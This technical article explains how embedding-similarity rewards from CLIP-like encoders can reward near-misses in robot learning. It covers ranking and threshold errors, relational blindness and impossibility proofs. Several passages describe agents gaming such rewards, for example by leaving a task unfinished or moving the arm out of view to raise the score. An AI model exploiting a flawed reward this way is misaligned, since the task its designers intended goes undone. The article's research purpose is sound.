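# False positives from embedding similarity to goal images or text descriptions

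## How embedding similarity becomes a reward, and what counts as a false positive

An embedding-similarity reward scores a robot or game agent by comparing its camera image with a picture or written description of the finished task. A neural network turns each of the two into a list of numbers, and the score rises as the lists become more alike. The method is attractive because nobody has to program a test for success or grade the agent's attempts. A recurring weakness is that a failed attempt can look much like a successful one, and it then tends to receive a similar score.

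### Why the agent needs a reward

In reinforcement learning an agent acts in small time steps and receives a number, the reward, as it goes. Training searches for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that maximises the expected return, which is the sum

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The reward defines the task. If it is high for the wrong states, the agent learns to reach the wrong states.

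A reward is easy to define in a game with a score, but not in a kitchen. *RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of lifting an object off the ground. A useful reward would grow with the object's height, which is readily available in a simulator but which a real robot has to work out from its sensors. A goal picture avoids this problem, since anyone can photograph a finished task. *Universal Planning Networks* (2018) proposed defining the reward as the distance to a target image, measured in a learned representation instead of in raw pixels. More recently, *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (2026) compares a robot's camera image with the end states of successful demonstrations, using the visual network inside the robot's own control policy.

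### Encoders and contrastive training

An encoder is a neural network that turns an image, a video or a text into a vector, called an embedding. The most common encoder in this literature is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). CLIP consists of two encoders, one for images and one for text, that produce vectors in the same space, so one can compare a picture directly with a sentence.

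The comparison uses cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular. Training is contrastive. Each step takes a batch of $N$ images with their $N$ captions and computes the similarity of every image with every caption. The $N$ real pairs should come out high and the $N^2 - N$ wrong pairings low. For image $i$, with embedding $v_i$ and caption embeddings $c_1, \dots, c_N$, training raises

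$$\log \frac{\exp(\cos(v_i, c_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(v_i, c_j)/\tau)}$$

and does the same with images and captions swapped. The temperature $\tau$, which training also adjusts, sets how sharply small differences in similarity count. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image had to match its own caption better than 32,767 others. This is a matching exercise. The objective contains no separate term for whether a condition stated in the caption holds in the picture.

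The image encoder in the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into a 7-by-7 grid of patches. It computes a vector for each patch (the patch features), then combines the information into a single vector of 512 numbers (the pooled embedding). Similarity rewards normally use only the pooled embedding.

The scores also fall in a narrow range. A cosine can run from −1 to 1, but *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021), which used CLIP to grade image captions, reports never observing a negative one, and its values generally lay between roughly 0 and 0.4. A good match between a picture and a sentence may therefore score 0.3, and the scores of two different states may differ by only a few hundredths.

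### The two formulas

A text-goal reward compares the current image $o$ with an instruction or description $l$. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, write it in its simplest form as

$$R_{\text{text}}(o) = \cos\big(f(o),\, h(l)\big) = \frac{f(o) \cdot h(l)}{\|f(o)\|\,\|h(l)\|}$$

where $f$ is the image encoder and $h$ the text encoder. With the prompt "a humanoid robot kneeling" and no other description of the task, they trained a simulated humanoid to kneel.

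A goal-image reward compares the current image with a picture $g$ of the finished task. Only one encoder is necessary, and the usual score is the negative distance between the embeddings:

$$S(o) = -\|f(o) - f(g)\|_2$$

*Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training* (Ma, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) uses this form for VIP, an encoder trained on videos of people doing everyday tasks so that distance to the last frame would track progress. VIP was trained this way because goal distances from existing encoders, including CLIP, made poor rewards. The reward can also use the cosine. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals $2 - 2\cos$, so both measures rank states in the same order, but the orders can differ if the vectors have unequal lengths.

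### From score to reward

The same similarity score can reach the agent in several ways, and the choice affects what a near-success is worth.

The simplest way to turn similarity into a reward is to give the agent the similarity score at every step. Rocamonde and colleagues do this, so an agent that stays for fifty steps in a state that scores 0.29 collects 0.29 fifty times. *MineDojo* (2022) also uses a running score, for agents in the game Minecraft, but computes it over a moving window of 16 video frames instead of one image.

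Ma and colleagues reward the change between steps instead:

$$R_t = S(o_{t+1}) - S(o_t) = (1-\gamma)\,S(o_{t+1}) + \big(\gamma S(o_{t+1}) - S(o_t)\big)$$

The right-hand side splits the reward into a scaled-down raw score and a "shaping" term that favours progress without changing which policy is best. The agent now gets no reward for standing still. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the last score minus the first. But the agent is still trying to increase the same $S$, so rewarding changes in $S$ does not correct cases where a failed state scores higher than a finished one. *Ag2Manip* (2024) makes a related adjustment, giving more weight to states that are closer to the goal than the starting state was.

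RoboCLIP gives a reward only at the end of an episode, and every earlier step earns zero. Sontakke and colleagues reduce the video of the whole episode from 128 frames to 32 and encode it as one vector. The reward is the scalar product of that vector and the embedding of a text or a demonstration video.

The last option is a yes/no signal. The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the general rule that the reward is 1 if the distance to the goal embedding is below some $\epsilon$, and 0 otherwise. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli, Baveja and colleagues, 2023) instead applies a threshold to probabilities derived from CLIP similarities. It computes the cosine similarity between the current image and each text in a set of goals, normalizes these into probabilities across the set, and gives a reward of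 1 if the probability of the correct text exceeds a threshold $\beta$. The episode then ends, so a false positive stops the agent before it has finished the task. Because the probabilities are relative, a failed state can pass if no other text in the set describes it better.

### Three failures that look like success

Suppose the instruction is to put the cup on the plate, but the robot sets it down beside the plate. The image shows every object the instruction mentions, along with the gripper that has just released the cup, and only the cup's position relative to the plate is wrong.

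In a task to pick up a block, the gripper might hover over the block without closing. From many camera angles this looks almost the same as a grasp, and an agent can hold the pose indefinitely.

In the last case, the goal is a photograph of a kitchen with a drawer shut. Before the robot moves, the drawer is still open, but most of the current image already matches the photograph because the wall, worktop, lamp and camera position are the same.

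Each of these states is a near-miss, meaning it resembles success but fails the task's condition. They differ in how much of the task remains. The cup needs one more short movement, the gripper still has to close and lift, and the robot has not started the drawer task.

The kitchen also brings in nuisance factors, such as viewpoint, lighting, background or distractor objects, which change the image but not whether the task is done. Sontakke and colleagues hoped that an encoder trained on varied videos would ignore them. *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?* (2022) used similarity to a goal as a stand-in for the reward when learning from recorded data. Its embeddings were so sensitive to occlusion that the researchers often had to remove the robot arm from the camera's view.

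### When is a high score an error?

A dense reward, which gives some credit before the task is done, should rise as the agent approaches the goal, because otherwise the agent has nothing to follow. A high score for a near-miss is therefore not necessarily a false positive. When Ma and colleagues replaced VIP's dense reward with one given only for true success, their agent solved none of the simulated kitchen tasks. How the reward rises toward the goal matters as much as where it peaks. Rocamonde and colleagues examined this reward landscape, the reward as a function of the states an agent can reach, in MountainCar, a standard exercise in which a car must get up a hill. They plotted the reward against the car's position and found that the maximum was in roughly the right place, but the slopes leading to it were poor. With the default graphics, they could not train an agent to succeed.

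So the cup beside the plate should score higher than the cup at the far end of the table. There is no such reason for the open drawer to score high, but a high score may still be harmless. If the background adds the same amount to every state, that amount cancels when we compare two states in that kitchen. The important comparison is between the near-miss and success. To see how this can go wrong, suppose the cup on the plate scores 0.31 in good light and 0.27 in dim light, the cup beside the plate scores 0.29 in good light, and the starting scene scores 0.24.

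A ranking error occurs when a near-miss scores higher than a real success. The misplaced cup in good light scores 0.29, while the correctly placed one in dim light scores 0.27. Nuisance factors such as lighting are an obvious cause, but the comparison alone does not show whether the failure scored too high or the success too low.

A threshold error is a near-miss that passes the threshold for success. At a threshold of 0.28, the misplaced cup passes. Raising the threshold to 0.30 rejects the cup, but the success in dim light is rejected at both settings. That rejection is a false negative, meaning a low or missing reward for a state or trajectory that does fulfil the task. Baumli and colleagues measure the trade-off by varying the threshold $\beta$ and plotting precision (how many of the rewarded states are real successes) against recall (how many of the real successes get a reward). The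 best threshold depends on which kind of error does more harm.

The remaining error can occur even when every success outscores every near-miss. The margin is the score of a success minus the score of a near-miss, here 0.31 − 0.29 = 0.02 in good light. Suppose that the reward comes at every step, that 50 steps remain, and that moving the cup onto the plate takes 20 of them, during which the gripper hides the cup and the score drops to 0.25. Ignoring discounting, leaving the cup where it is earns 50 × 0.29 = 14.5. Finishing earns 20 × 0.25 + 30 × 0.31 = 14.3. The agent does better by not finishing. In general, with $H$ steps left, $k$ steps of work, a margin $m$ and a drop of $d$ below the near-miss score along the way, finishing pays only if

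$$(H-k)\,m > k\,d$$

With 100 steps left, finishing the task would yield more reward than not finishing in this example. If the episode ended on success, as in some set-ups, finishing would yield far less than not finishing, a total of only 5.3. When the reward is the change in similarity between steps, any positive margin makes the finished state worth more, although training noise can easily obscure a very small margin.

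A false positive is a reward for a failed state or trajectory that is high enough to count as success (a threshold error) or to exceed the reward for a successful one (a ranking error). Scoring successes above failures by too small a margin is a separate defect, because the ranking is correct, but it can also leave an agent hovering over the block without completing the task.

### The stricter definition

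Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, use a much lower threshold. They count any reward above zero as a false positive if the trajectory does not satisfy the instruction, and a reward of about zero as a false negative if it does. This fits their setting, where the true reward is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, and where the similarity scores add up. In the existing systems they describe, the agent collects the score for an instruction until the total reaches a cap, such as 2.0, and then moves on to the next instruction. At 0.25 a step, an agent that never carried out the instruction would reach that cap after eight steps. Huang, Liu and colleagues also report that small unearned rewards harm learning more than missing rewards do.

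Read literally, though, the rule condemns nearly everything. If raw CLIP cosines are practically never negative, as Hessel and colleagues found, then almost every frame before completion is a false positive, including the steady rise that a dense reward is supposed to provide. False negatives all but vanish. With the invented scores from above, the definitions sort the states like this:

| State | Score | Any reward above zero | Threshold of 0.28 | Ranking |
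|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup on plate, good light | 0.31 | correct | correct | above every failure |
| Cup on plate, dim light | 0.27 | correct | false negative | below one failure |
| Cup beside plate, good light | 0.29 | false positive | false positive | false positive |
| Starting scene | 0.24 | false positive | correct | correct |

Huang and colleagues also define false positives in terms of value. The value of a state is the return that the best possible agent would collect from there on, and a false positive is a score that overestimates it. Fewer near-misses count as false positives under this definition. With a single reward of 1 at the goal and $\gamma = 0.99$, a cup ten steps from the plate has a value of about 0.90, so a score of 0.29 is not an overestimate. They argue that every false positive in the first sense is also one in the second, but their proof starts from a failed trajectory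 with a "high reward". The implication does not seem to hold for a low score like this one, at least if the score itself is the estimate of value.

To measure false positives during training in environments without a fixed camera, they count steps and treat any reward that arrives before the agent reaches the goal state as a false positive. By that measure, a reward given an instant before the cup touches the plate is also an error, though a much smaller one than a reward for the open drawer.

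## Theory: why one similarity score gives near-misses most of the credit

A success and a near-miss typically differ in one respect and match in almost everything else the camera records. For example, the cup may be on the plate or beside it, while the table, the plate and the light are the same. The shared parts of the scene make up most of the similarity score. The difference that determines success may contribute very little, or nothing if it is lost before the score is computed.

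### Where the difference can get lost

The image may not show the difference between a near-miss and a success. From a low camera, a cup in front of a plate can look like it is on the plate, because a flat image leaves out depth. The robot's arm may also hide the cup, and contact force is visible only through its effects.

The encoder may lose it. The picture shows the difference, but the pooled embedding comes out practically the same for both states.

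The score may be insensitive to it. The two embeddings differ in a consistent way, yet their cosines with the goal are almost equal.

The margin is tiny in every case, but the remedies have little in common. A second camera can add missing depth, for example, but rewording the instruction cannot restore information that the encoder has lost. In *Discarded or Unreachable?*, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026) distinguish two kinds of failure with left and right. In a pooling failure, the patch features contain the relation but the pooled embedding has lost it. In an access failure, the pooled embedding contains the relation but similarity to captions does not reflect it. Rocamonde and colleagues attribute some of their failed tasks to CLIP's limited spatial reasoning, which could be either kind of failure.

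Each place has its own test, and every test needs pairs of images that match except in the condition that decides success. A simulator can produce these pairs by loading the same scene twice and moving one object in one copy.

Asking people to pick out the success from a pair of images, one of a success and one of a near-miss, tests whether the images contain enough information to tell them apart. The images should be shown at the resolution the encoder receives. If people can only guess, the information is probably missing, though a classifier trained on raw pixels might find cues that people miss.

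A probe, a small classifier trained to predict success or failure from the frozen encoder's pooled embedding, can test the encoder. It has to work on objects and scenes absent from its training, since it may have memorised the ones it was trained on. A probe's failure is weaker evidence than its success, because the probe may be too weak to detect the signal. To check for this, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou planted an artificial label in the embeddings, as faint as the signal they were looking for, and confirmed that their nonlinear probes could recover it. If the pooled embedding lacks the relation but the patch features of the same images contain it, the loss happened in pooling.

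Counting how often the success gets a higher cosine than the near-miss tests the score. If the probe distinguishes successes from near-misses but the success scores higher only about half the time, the embedding contains the difference and the score is insensitive to it.

Left and right allow a particularly clean version of these tests, because mirroring a picture swaps them and changes little else. Let $z(I)$ be the embedding of image $I$ and $z(FI)$ that of its mirror image. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou isolate the part that mirroring reverses:

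$$z^-(I) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(I) - z(FI)\big)$$

For any fixed vector $w$, the scores of a photograph and its mirror image differ by $2\,w \cdot z^-(I)$, so a caption can score one above the other only through $z^-$. One can train a probe on $z^-$ and then check whether the caption "a dog to the left of a sofa" gives the correct photograph the higher score. Both kinds of failure occurred, depending on the pictures. This test does not work for most robot tasks, because a cup on a plate is still on the plate in the mirror image.

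With the cup beside the plate, an image from a camera above the table clearly shows where the cup is. That information must therefore be lost later, in either the encoder or the similarity score, and only a probe can show which.

In the hovering-gripper example, the problem is probably the image itself. The fingers may hide the gap, and even a perfect view of closed fingers does not show whether they press hard enough to lift the block. If people cannot tell successful grasps from failed ones in the images, a new encoder will not help. A goal image of the block in the air might help, because it shows that the grasp held.

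The open drawer is easy to see from most angles, and a probe would probably detect it. A goal-image score responds to the drawer too, but also to the wall, the worktop and the lamp, which fill more of the picture.

### How a goal image divides up the score

The following numbers are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose that the embedding of the goal image has length 1 and consists of three perpendicular parts: one for the objects and scene, one for the relation that decides success, and one for the lighting. The squared lengths of the parts add up to 1, so we can treat them as shares. Let them be 0.90, 0.04 and 0.06:

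$$g = \sqrt{0.90}\,a + \sqrt{0.04}\,r + \sqrt{0.06}\,n$$

where $a$, $r$ and $n$ are perpendicular unit vectors. A near-miss in the same lighting has the same $a$ and $n$, but its relation part now points in a direction $r'$ perpendicular to all three. Its cosine with the goal is 0.90 + 0 + 0.06 = 0.96. A real success in new lighting keeps $a$ and $r$ and loses the match with $n$, so it scores 0.90 + 0.04 + 0 = 0.94. The failure wins.

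| State | Objects and scene | Relation | Lighting | Cosine with goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, goal's lighting | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Near-miss, goal's lighting | 0.90 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.96 |
| Success, new lighting | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Near-miss, new lighting | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |

In general, call the relation's share $\rho$ and the nuisance factor's share $\nu$. The near-miss scores $1-\rho$ and the success scores $1-\nu$, so the near-miss wins whenever

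$$\rho < \nu$$

This rule does not depend on the share of the objects and scene. Removing that share and rescaling the remainder to length 1 would give 0.60 for the near-miss and 0.40 for the success. The scores would be further apart but still in the wrong order. Using distance instead of similarity gives the same wrong order, since the near-miss is 0.28 from the goal and the success is 0.35.

The rule assumes that the changed parts become exactly perpendicular to the old ones. If the relation part has a cosine of $c_r$ with its old direction and the nuisance part has a cosine of $c_n$ with its own, the near-miss scores higher than the success when $\rho(1-c_r) < \nu(1-c_n)$. Dimming a lamp slightly might leave $c_n$ at 0.5, and the success would then score 0.97, higher than the near-miss. The success would also score higher if the near-miss reversed the relation part completely ($c_r=-1$),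 since the near-miss would drop to 0.92.

Within either lighting condition, the success scores 0.04 higher than the near-miss, so an agent that trains under constant light gets the correct ranking, though by a small margin. A fixed threshold can still cause errors when the light changes. A threshold of 0.95 would accept the near-miss in the original light and reject the success in new light. Nuisance factors that the agent can control also cause problems. Suppose the 0.06 difference came from the position of the robot's arm instead of the lighting, because someone photographed the goal with the arm out of the way. The agent would then gain 0.06 by moving its arm out of view and only 0.04 by finishing the task.

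In the drawer task, the robot starts with a similarity score of 0.96 if nothing else differs from the photograph. Rewarding only the change in score removes the initial 0.96, but the total reward for completing the task is still at most 0.04.

The parts of a real embedding are not labelled and may not be perpendicular. The shares depend on the picture as well as the encoder. A close-up of the drawer would probably raise the relation's share, because it would leave out the wall and the lamp.

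### The margin under a text goal

With a written goal, the background no longer raises the score just by matching, since the instruction may not mention the wall. The difference in score between the near-miss and the success depends on how far the embedding moves between them, and in which direction.

Let $v_s$ and $v_m$ be the unit embeddings of a success and a near-miss, and $t$ the unit embedding of the instruction. The margin is

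$$v_s \cdot t - v_m \cdot t = (v_s - v_m)\cdot t = \|v_s - v_m\| \cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the change in the image embedding and the text vector. If the encoder loses the difference, the length is close to zero. If the score is insensitive to it, the length may be healthy but the change runs almost perpendicular to $t$. A negative cosine means that the near-miss wins.

Suppose the embeddings of a near-miss and a success have a cosine of 0.96 with each other, as in the illustration above. The length of the change is $\sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.96} \approx 0.28$, so a margin of 0.02, like the cup's in good light in the earlier example, corresponds to $\cos\varphi \approx 0.07$. Two random directions in a 512-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.04, positive or negative. A margin of 0.02 is therefore not much better than a random direction would give in place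 of the instruction's embedding, if its sign happened to favor the success.

The same formula gives the effect of a nuisance factor such as dimmer light, which also moves the embedding by some length at some angle to $t$. A ranking error occurs if the resulting drop in score exceeds the margin.

Mostajabdaveh and Zhou use a related formula for choosing between two captions. It multiplies the length of the image difference, the length of the caption difference, and the cosine of the angle between the two. They attribute the trouble with left and right to the angle. But the captions are also very close together. In the public encoders they tested, the embeddings for "left" and "right" had a cosine between 0.972 and 0.996.

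This matters if the same encoder has to reward opposite instructions. Let $m_L$ be the margin by which the left-hand arrangement beats the right-hand one under the "left" instruction $t_L$, and $m_R$ the reverse margin under the "right" instruction $t_R$. With $\Delta$ for the difference between the two image embeddings,

$$m_L + m_R = \Delta \cdot (t_L - t_R) \le \|\Delta\|\,\|t_L - t_R\|$$

The instructions have a cosine similarity of 0.987, which puts them 0.16 apart. With an image difference of 0.28, the two margins can average at most about 0.023, and only if the image difference and the instruction difference point in the same direction. If the cosine between those differences were typical of random directions, the margins would average 0.001.

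A small margin is still usable if the scores hardly vary otherwise. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou account for this by comparing the margin with the scatter of scores within each class. Adapted to a reward with a threshold halfway between the average success and the average near-miss, their formula becomes

$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $m$ is the average margin, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the scores within a class, and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. If both $m$ and $\sigma$ are 0.02, the threshold sorts 69% of states correctly. Halving the scatter raises this to 84%.

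The original formula predicted caption-matching accuracy with an average error of 0.016 for left and right and 0.022 for the vertical relations. The vertical result is more convincing because those accuracies ranged from 0.505 to 0.728, whereas the left-right accuracies were all close to one half and therefore easy to predict.

The formula for the margin is also a reason to consider changing the direction along which the score is measured. Rocamonde and colleagues pair the goal "a humanoid robot kneeling" with a neutral "baseline" description, such as "a humanoid robot". At full strength, their adjustment projects the image embedding onto the line through the two text embeddings, so only changes along that line affect the reward. This removes the effect of lighting if it is perpendicular to the line, but it also removes the effect of the deciding relation if the encoder represents that relation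 differently in images and in text. They acknowledge that the line may miss relevant information, so they make the strength adjustable.

### Why training gives little pressure to encode relations

CLIP's training rewards picking the right caption out of a batch. If a picture shows a cup on a plate and no other caption in the batch mentions both objects, the nouns are enough to find the right caption without the word "on".

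Some invented numbers show how strong this effect can be. Let the right caption have a cosine of 0.30 with the picture, each of the 32,767 wrong captions 0.10, and the temperature be 0.01. The loss is

$$\log\big(1 + 32{,}767\,e^{-(0.30-0.10)/0.01}\big) \approx 0.00007$$

so there is almost nothing left to gain. Now replace one wrong caption with "a cup beside a plate", and let it also score 0.30. The loss jumps to about $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, ten thousand times as much. Training would then push the two captions apart, but only in batches that contain such a pair. Real batches hold many captions that are closer to the right one than 0.10, so the real loss is higher, but most of those can also be told apart by what they name.

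Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, made this argument and tested it. (A bag of words is a sentence's words without their order.) The researchers reasoned that if a model can find the right caption even when its words are scrambled, then finding captions does not require word order. On the 5,000 test images of COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, CLIP ranked a correct caption first for 50.3% of images. Shuffling only the nouns and adjectives reduced this to 42.0%, and shuffling all the words reduced it to 34.1%. In another test, they cut each image into nine pieces and rearranged them, which reduced it to 28.4%.

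Yuksekgonul and colleagues call such losses marginal. That understates the loss for CLIP, which got about a third fewer answers right when all the words were shuffled. But random guessing among thousands of captions would score close to zero, so most of CLIP's ability evidently does not depend on word order. The test with rearranged images is harder to interpret because cutting up a picture damages the objects as well as their arrangement. These tests also only cover finding captions after training. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call it a hypothesis that the same shortcut explains what CLIP learned during training.

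If the hypothesis is right, harder batches should help. To check, Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained CLIP further on COCO, adding images that closely resembled the originals and captions with swapped words. Accuracy at choosing between sentences like "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse" rose from 63% for CLIP to 81% for the resulting model, NegCLIP. Accuracy at matching attributes to objects rose from 62% to 71%. But the test sentences contain much the same kind of swap as the added captions, so the gains may partly reflect practice on the test format.

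Training meant to teach models left from right has had mixed results. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou trained 24 CLIP models from scratch on 373,528 images. The models whose training captions all stated a true spatial relation averaged 50.0% accuracy at matching captions to the correct photograph, which is chance. Putting each example's left-right counterpart into the same batch gave accuracies between 47.1% and 52.9%. But *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models* (Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa, 2026) found that small encoders did learn left and right from the same type of training. The scenes in that study were one-dimensional and contained one or two objects. A greater variety of labels was the main thing that helped the encoders handle new pairs of objects.

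So contrastive training can teach such a relation, but adding the missing captions does not reliably do it. The lack of pressure to learn relations is a plausible reason why encoders neglect them, though probably not the only obstacle. This explanation also applies only to encoders that learn from captions, so VIP, which learned from the order of video frames, would need a separate one.

### The impossibility proof

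In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that no amount of training could fix the problem. They imagine perfect encoders that can place every image and text anywhere on a sphere of unit vectors, with cosine as the only measure of similarity, and ask whether any placement would be right.

To keep the argument manageable, they consider a small world. It has no more types of object than the space has dimensions, no type is a special case of another, and each type has one representative picture and one text. If even this world has no ideal placement, a richer one cannot have one either. The placement has to meet four conditions:

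- **Objects.** A picture matches the names of the objects in it better than the names of absent ones. Pictures of the same object with different attributes or positions are closer to each other than to pictures of another object.
- **Attributes.** A picture of a red car matches "red" better than a picture of a black car does. A red car with a black ball does not get the same embedding as a black car with a red ball.
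- **Space.** Different positions or relations give different embeddings, and pictures that share a relation are closer than pictures that do not.
- **Negation.** A text and its negation are less similar than any other pair, a picture of a cat matches "not a cat" worse than it matches other texts, and "not a cat" and "not a dog" are closer to each other than "cat" and "dog" are.

The condition on objects already requires near-misses to score fairly high. A picture of a cup beside a plate must be closer to one of a cup on a plate than to an unrelated picture. That is reasonable for finding pictures, but it leaves a smaller range of scores for telling success from failure.

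The proof begins with a picture of two objects, whose own embeddings are $i_1$ and $i_2$. Kang and colleagues say that the ideal embedding $u$ should be as similar as possible to these two and as dissimilar as possible to all $M-2$ others:

$$u = \arg\max_{\|u\|=1}\; u \cdot \Big(i_1 + i_2 - \sum_{j=3}^{M} i_j\Big)$$

If the objects spread evenly around the sphere, all $M$ embeddings add up to roughly zero. The sum over the absent objects is then about $-(i_1+i_2)$, the bracket becomes $2(i_1+i_2)$, and the best choice is

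$$u = \frac{i_1 + i_2}{\|i_1 + i_2\|}$$

This is the superposition lemma: the embedding of two objects is the normalised sum of their separate embeddings.

The first information lost is which attribute belongs to which object. In the proof, making a car red shifts its embedding slightly towards that of the text "red", and the same goes for a ball. By the lemma, the embedding of a red car with a black ball is then car + ball + a little "red" + a little "black". A black car with a red ball has the same sum, so the two images have the same embedding.

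For spatial relations, Kang and colleagues compare three pictures using two sentences about positions, $t_1$ and $t_2$, and one about a relation, $t_3$. Picture A fits all three sentences, B fits only the positions, and C only the relation. Each picture's spatial part should point towards the sentences that fit and away from those that do not, which gives

$$e_A \propto t_1+t_2+t_3,\qquad e_B \propto t_1+t_2-t_3,\qquad e_C \propto -t_1-t_2+t_3$$

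A shares something with B and something with C, so $e_A\cdot e_B$ and $e_A\cdot e_C$ should both be positive. But $e_C = -e_B$, so $e_A\cdot e_C = -(e_A\cdot e_B)$, and the two products can't both be positive.

Similar reasoning implies that "left of" and "right of" are exact opposites. "Beside" covers both, so its ideal embedding is halfway between them, where the spatial parts cancel and leave only the embedding of "a cup and a plate". If that were right, an instruction to put the cup beside the plate would be equivalent to asking for any picture that contains both.

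For negation, the conditions put "not a cat" exactly opposite "cat". Reversing two vectors leaves the cosine between them unchanged, so "not a cat" and "not a dog" are no closer than "cat" and "dog". *SpaceVLM* (Kazemi Ranjbar, Alhamoud and Ghassemi, 2025) also argues that one vector cannot represent "not a cat". It assumes that every picture without a cat scores at least $\beta+\delta$ and every picture of a cat scores at most $\beta$. It then derives $\beta+\delta \le 0$ and concludes that the margin $\delta$ cannot be positive. That does not follow, because $\beta$ can be negative. For example, a vector pointing away from cats could give cats −0.3 and everything else about 0, a margin of about 0.3.

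### How far the proof reaches

The superposition lemma is also open to challenge. The condition on objects requires only that present objects score higher than absent ones, and many embeddings satisfy it. The proof replaces this with a maximisation, which by design leaves a single solution and no room for anything else. Suppose that the object embeddings are perpendicular, that each text coincides with its object, and that the space has a direction $r$ to spare. Then

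$$u' = \sqrt{0.96}\,\frac{i_1+i_2}{\|i_1+i_2\|} + \sqrt{0.04}\,r$$

has a cosine of 0.69 with each object present, compared with 0.71 before, and 0 with every absent one. It satisfies the condition on object names and still devotes a share of 0.04 to the relation. Kang and colleagues themselves add a part of this kind when they turn to space.

The spatial contradiction depends on moving an embedding away from sentences that do not fit. If those sentences are ignored instead, $e_B$ becomes $t_1+t_2$ and $e_C$ becomes $t_3$. With perpendicular sentence embeddings, A then has a positive cosine with both B (0.82) and C (0.58), which removes the contradiction.

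The proof about attributes assumes that "red" shifts every object in the same direction. An encoder could instead learn a separate direction for "red car". Kang and colleagues added random noise to the shift, and the two pictures still had a cosine of approximately 1. But their condition only requires a cosine below 1, and random noise is a poor substitute for a shift that an encoder has learned.

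CLIP does not behave as the attribute proof predicts. If both pairings of colours and objects had the same embedding, no probe could tell them apart. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, trained linear probes to name the colour of a given object in scenes with two objects. On CLEVR, a set of computer-generated pictures of simple shapes, the probes were right 96% of the time. Random guessing among eight colours would give 12%, but a probe that knows which two colours are present can do better by guessing between them. So they also trained encoders to recognise the colours without linking them to objects, and probes on those image embeddings reached 66%. CLIP's image embedding therefore contained the pairing, but its cosine score was nearly insensitive to it, picking the correct caption over the swapped one only 56%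 of the time.

Kang and colleagues also argue that no new projection or scoring rule on top of the embeddings can help, and that a score has to use the patch features, as their own replacement does. In support of this, they trained a small network to score pairs of pooled embeddings, and it got 25.4% on a four-way test of spatial relations where guessing gives 25%. However, Koishigarina and colleagues improved the matching of attributes with a single linear transformation of the text embeddings. The results may both hold, since Koishigarina and colleagues tested colour and Kang and colleagues tested position.

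The proof requires one arrangement that works for every object, attribute and relation at once, but a reward does not need such an ideal space. A reward for putting a cup on a plate only needs $(v_s - v_m)\cdot t$ to be positive, and large enough to stand out from the scatter, in the states the robot will actually encounter. Whenever a linear probe can separate the successes from the near-misses, some direction $t$ makes this product positive, but there may not be a sentence whose embedding points that way. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou searched a million captions for one that would rank left and right correctly, and found one for only one of ten encoders.

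## Picture-and-caption tests of spatial relations and object states

Researchers can test without a robot whether an encoder distinguishes a cup on a plate from a cup beside it. They photograph both arrangements, write a caption for each, and check whether each photograph scores higher with its own caption than with the other. Most captioned photographs are unsuitable for this test because the relation can be guessed from the objects. A mug is nearly always on a table, so a model can do well by choosing "on" whatever the picture shows. Using photographs that differ only in the arrangement prevents this.

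### What's Up

Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, built a test of spatial relations from 820 photographs of household objects, in sets of four. In about half of the sets, the photographs show an object on, under, to the left of and to the right of a table, chair or armchair. In the others, they show one object in front of, behind, to the left of and to the right of another on a black tabletop. The camera stood on a tripod and the lighting hardly changed, so the photographs in a set differ almost only in how the objects are arranged.

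The model gets one photograph and four captions that differ only in the preposition. It is right if the correct caption scores highest, so guessing gives 25%. People got a sample of 100 entirely right. There is also a stricter score for pairs of opposites, which counts only if the model is right about both the mug on the table and the mug under it. These were some of the results on the furniture photographs:

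| Model | Single photographs | Pairs of opposites |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 30.3% | 0.5% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 26.5% | 1.0% |
| NegCLIP | 32.5% | 5.3% |
| XVLM (16M), which processes picture and caption together | 50.7% | 31.1% |
| BLIP, trained further to answer questions about pictures | 57.8% | 44.2% |
| Guessing | 25.0% | 6.3% |

CLIP scores far below chance on pairs of photographs, which happens when a model gives the same answer to both. A model that always prefers "on" is right about a mug on a table and wrong about a mug under it, so it fails every such pair. Kamath and colleagues found that some models chose the same one or two prepositions for every photograph. A reward based on such a model's scores would depend on the objects and the wording, and hardly at all on where the robot put the mug.

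The researchers also recoloured 25 of the objects and used the same test format to ask for the right colour. Four CLIP-type models averaged 100% on colour, compared with 31% on prepositions, so the format does not explain the low preposition score.

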